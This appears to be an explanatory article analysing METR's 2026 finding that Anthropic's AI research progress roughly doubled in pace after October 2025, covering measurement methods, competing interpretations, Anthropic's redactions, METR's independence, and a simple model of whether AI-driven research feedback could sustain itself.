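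METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models after October 2025 as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent rate as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

The result depends partly on METR's data from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published a lower figure in its Haiku 5.5 documentation, and METR attributes the difference to the newer models in its own data.

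| Estimate of the speed-up | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | |
| METR's main measurement | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR's measurement with other methods of analysis | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's measurement with all developers' models included | 1.4 | |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 |

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 is a 95% confidence interval that reflects uncertainty within one method. The estimate also depends on the method chosen, and one alternative gives almost no acceleration. METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

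dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a different story also fits. In this version, capabilities jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues that a jump alone can't explain the data, and dprkay agrees, but part of the apparent change in pace could still come from the jump. dprkay also suspects that two of the internal models are further versions of models already on the graph. If so, METR has fewer independent measurements than it seems.

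The index also covers only part of what a researcher does. Salvaggio points out that companies now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, especially in code and mathematics. Scores on such tests can rise quickly while other abilities lag. METR accepts this limit and applies its estimate only to well-specified tasks. These include an architecture search with an automatic score, but not deciding which fault in an architecture is worth fixing.

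### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which does not mean that AI does 80% of the research. If Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, then on the simplest reading AI supplies about 0.8 of the extra year, and without AI the company would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as it used to.

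METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's summary of METR's reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR itself thinks such causes played a large part in late 2025.

nostalgebraist objects to this reasoning in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments on LessWrong. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These learn to work through problems at length by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's models began to improve faster, by a similar factor, only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI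 did.

If OpenAI's faster pace lasted without much help from AI, then Anthropic's lasting speedup is weak evidence that AI is responsible. The objection would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, since some of those companies had already sped up. METR says its estimate may be too high, and lists unusually slow progress at Anthropic before the change as one reason.

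But the objection relies on public scores, which are sparse and noisy, while METR also saw internal records that give direct evidence about the cause. Its interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling caused by AI, though METR admits that they are hard to interpret. The 80% figure is best treated as an informed guess. The evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up is considerably stronger than the public evidence about the cause.

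According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. But METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

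This falls far short of a model redesigning itself. If a researcher has an idea for a new memory update and gets Claude to code and test it in an afternoon, architecture research has sped up, but the idea came from the researcher. Claude might instead suggest the update itself. Both cases could raise the index equally, so we can't tell from the acceleration which is more common.

METR's records on training efficiency might help, since a better architecture can make training more efficient. But better data or a better optimiser can do the same, so even these records would need a breakdown by cause. Anthropic has chosen not to publish what is driving the acceleration, and nothing public so far shows that AI-designed architectures contributed to it.

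### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. METR could publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to fit it together.

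Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he gave two reasons for them: the information was commercially valuable, and publishing it could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is plausible, because a list of the most effective ways to automate AI research would help any competitor. But Anthropic would have a commercial motive to remove the same material even if it posed no danger, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied to which passage.

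Anthropic has set a threshold for when AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development more closely. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

METR also read the private version of that report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differs from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but few readers would have guessed that it was so close to two.

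METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, and the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. METR's later estimate doesn't necessarily contradict this, since it used newer models and its range extends well below two.

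### Is METR independent enough?

Salvaggio describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors, and its report as "commissioned by Anthropic". McCandlish confirms that Anthropic started the process. "Commissioned" could suggest a fee, but METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which in this case it used mostly for data analysis.

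METR also depends on companies for access, which gives it a reason to avoid criticising them. Its record suggests that it is willing to criticise Anthropic anyway. In May, METR (2026) found that the evidence in an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since.

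Anthropic's financial interest is harder to assess, because the company had reasons both to welcome the finding and to dislike it. It was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and news that its models were improving twice as fast might please investors. But the finding also drew attention to a safety threshold that Anthropic had said it had not reached, weeks after its chief executive had called for the whole industry to slow down.

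Nobody else can repeat the analysis yet. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed on a figure of about two, but the team had disagreements, and readers can't judge who was right without the evidence. Anthropic has promised a report with its own analysis, which would give readers more to compare, but Anthropic also chose the redactions.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Even a large acceleration in AI research could stop. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discussed an economic model of whether the feedback between better AI and faster research could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. That depends mainly on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one.

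A simplified version needs only two numbers. Suppose that each new generation of AI makes research $s$ times as fast, and that the next equal improvement takes $h$ times as much research. If one generation takes $T$ months, the next takes

$$T_{\text{next}} = T \times \frac{h}{s}$$

Suppose $s = 1.5$ and the first generation takes 12 months. If $h = 1.8$, the next two generations take 14.4 and 17.3 months, so progress slows down even though AI helps more each time. If $h = 1.2$, they take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If this continued forever, infinitely many generations would fit into five years, so something outside the formula, such as the supply of chips or the time a training run takes, would eventually limit the pace.

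METR's figure of 1.9 does not give either number. If AI doubled the speed of research once and then stopped getting better at it, a graph of capabilities over time would become twice as steep and then stay straight, as long as improvements got no harder to find. A self-sustaining acceleration would keep making the line steeper. METR compares one rate before October 2025 with one rate after it, and a single year of noisy scores is little data for detecting any further steepening.

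Companies have been adding computing and staff for years, which complicates the test because it can keep progress steady even while each improvement takes more research. To show that AI's feedback is strong enough by itself, researchers would have to separate its contribution from that of the added computing and staff. METR's estimate of 80% is an attempt to do this for the recent acceleration, but it doesn't show how much harder the next improvement will be.

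METR found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident about this because its view of possible obstacles changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. thezvi is less cautious and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures for Claude-led research and got near-complete automation by the end of 2027.

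Such extrapolations depend on the remaining work being no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over. If it is harder, the speedup could stall, as in the project with the infinitely fast coder, which can at most double its speed until AI also takes over part of the other half. In the shadow evaluations, agents were weak at some of that other work, such as choosing hypotheses and recognising when to start again. Anthropic's newest internal models have since overtaken the ones those agents ran on, but no comparable test of the newer models is public.
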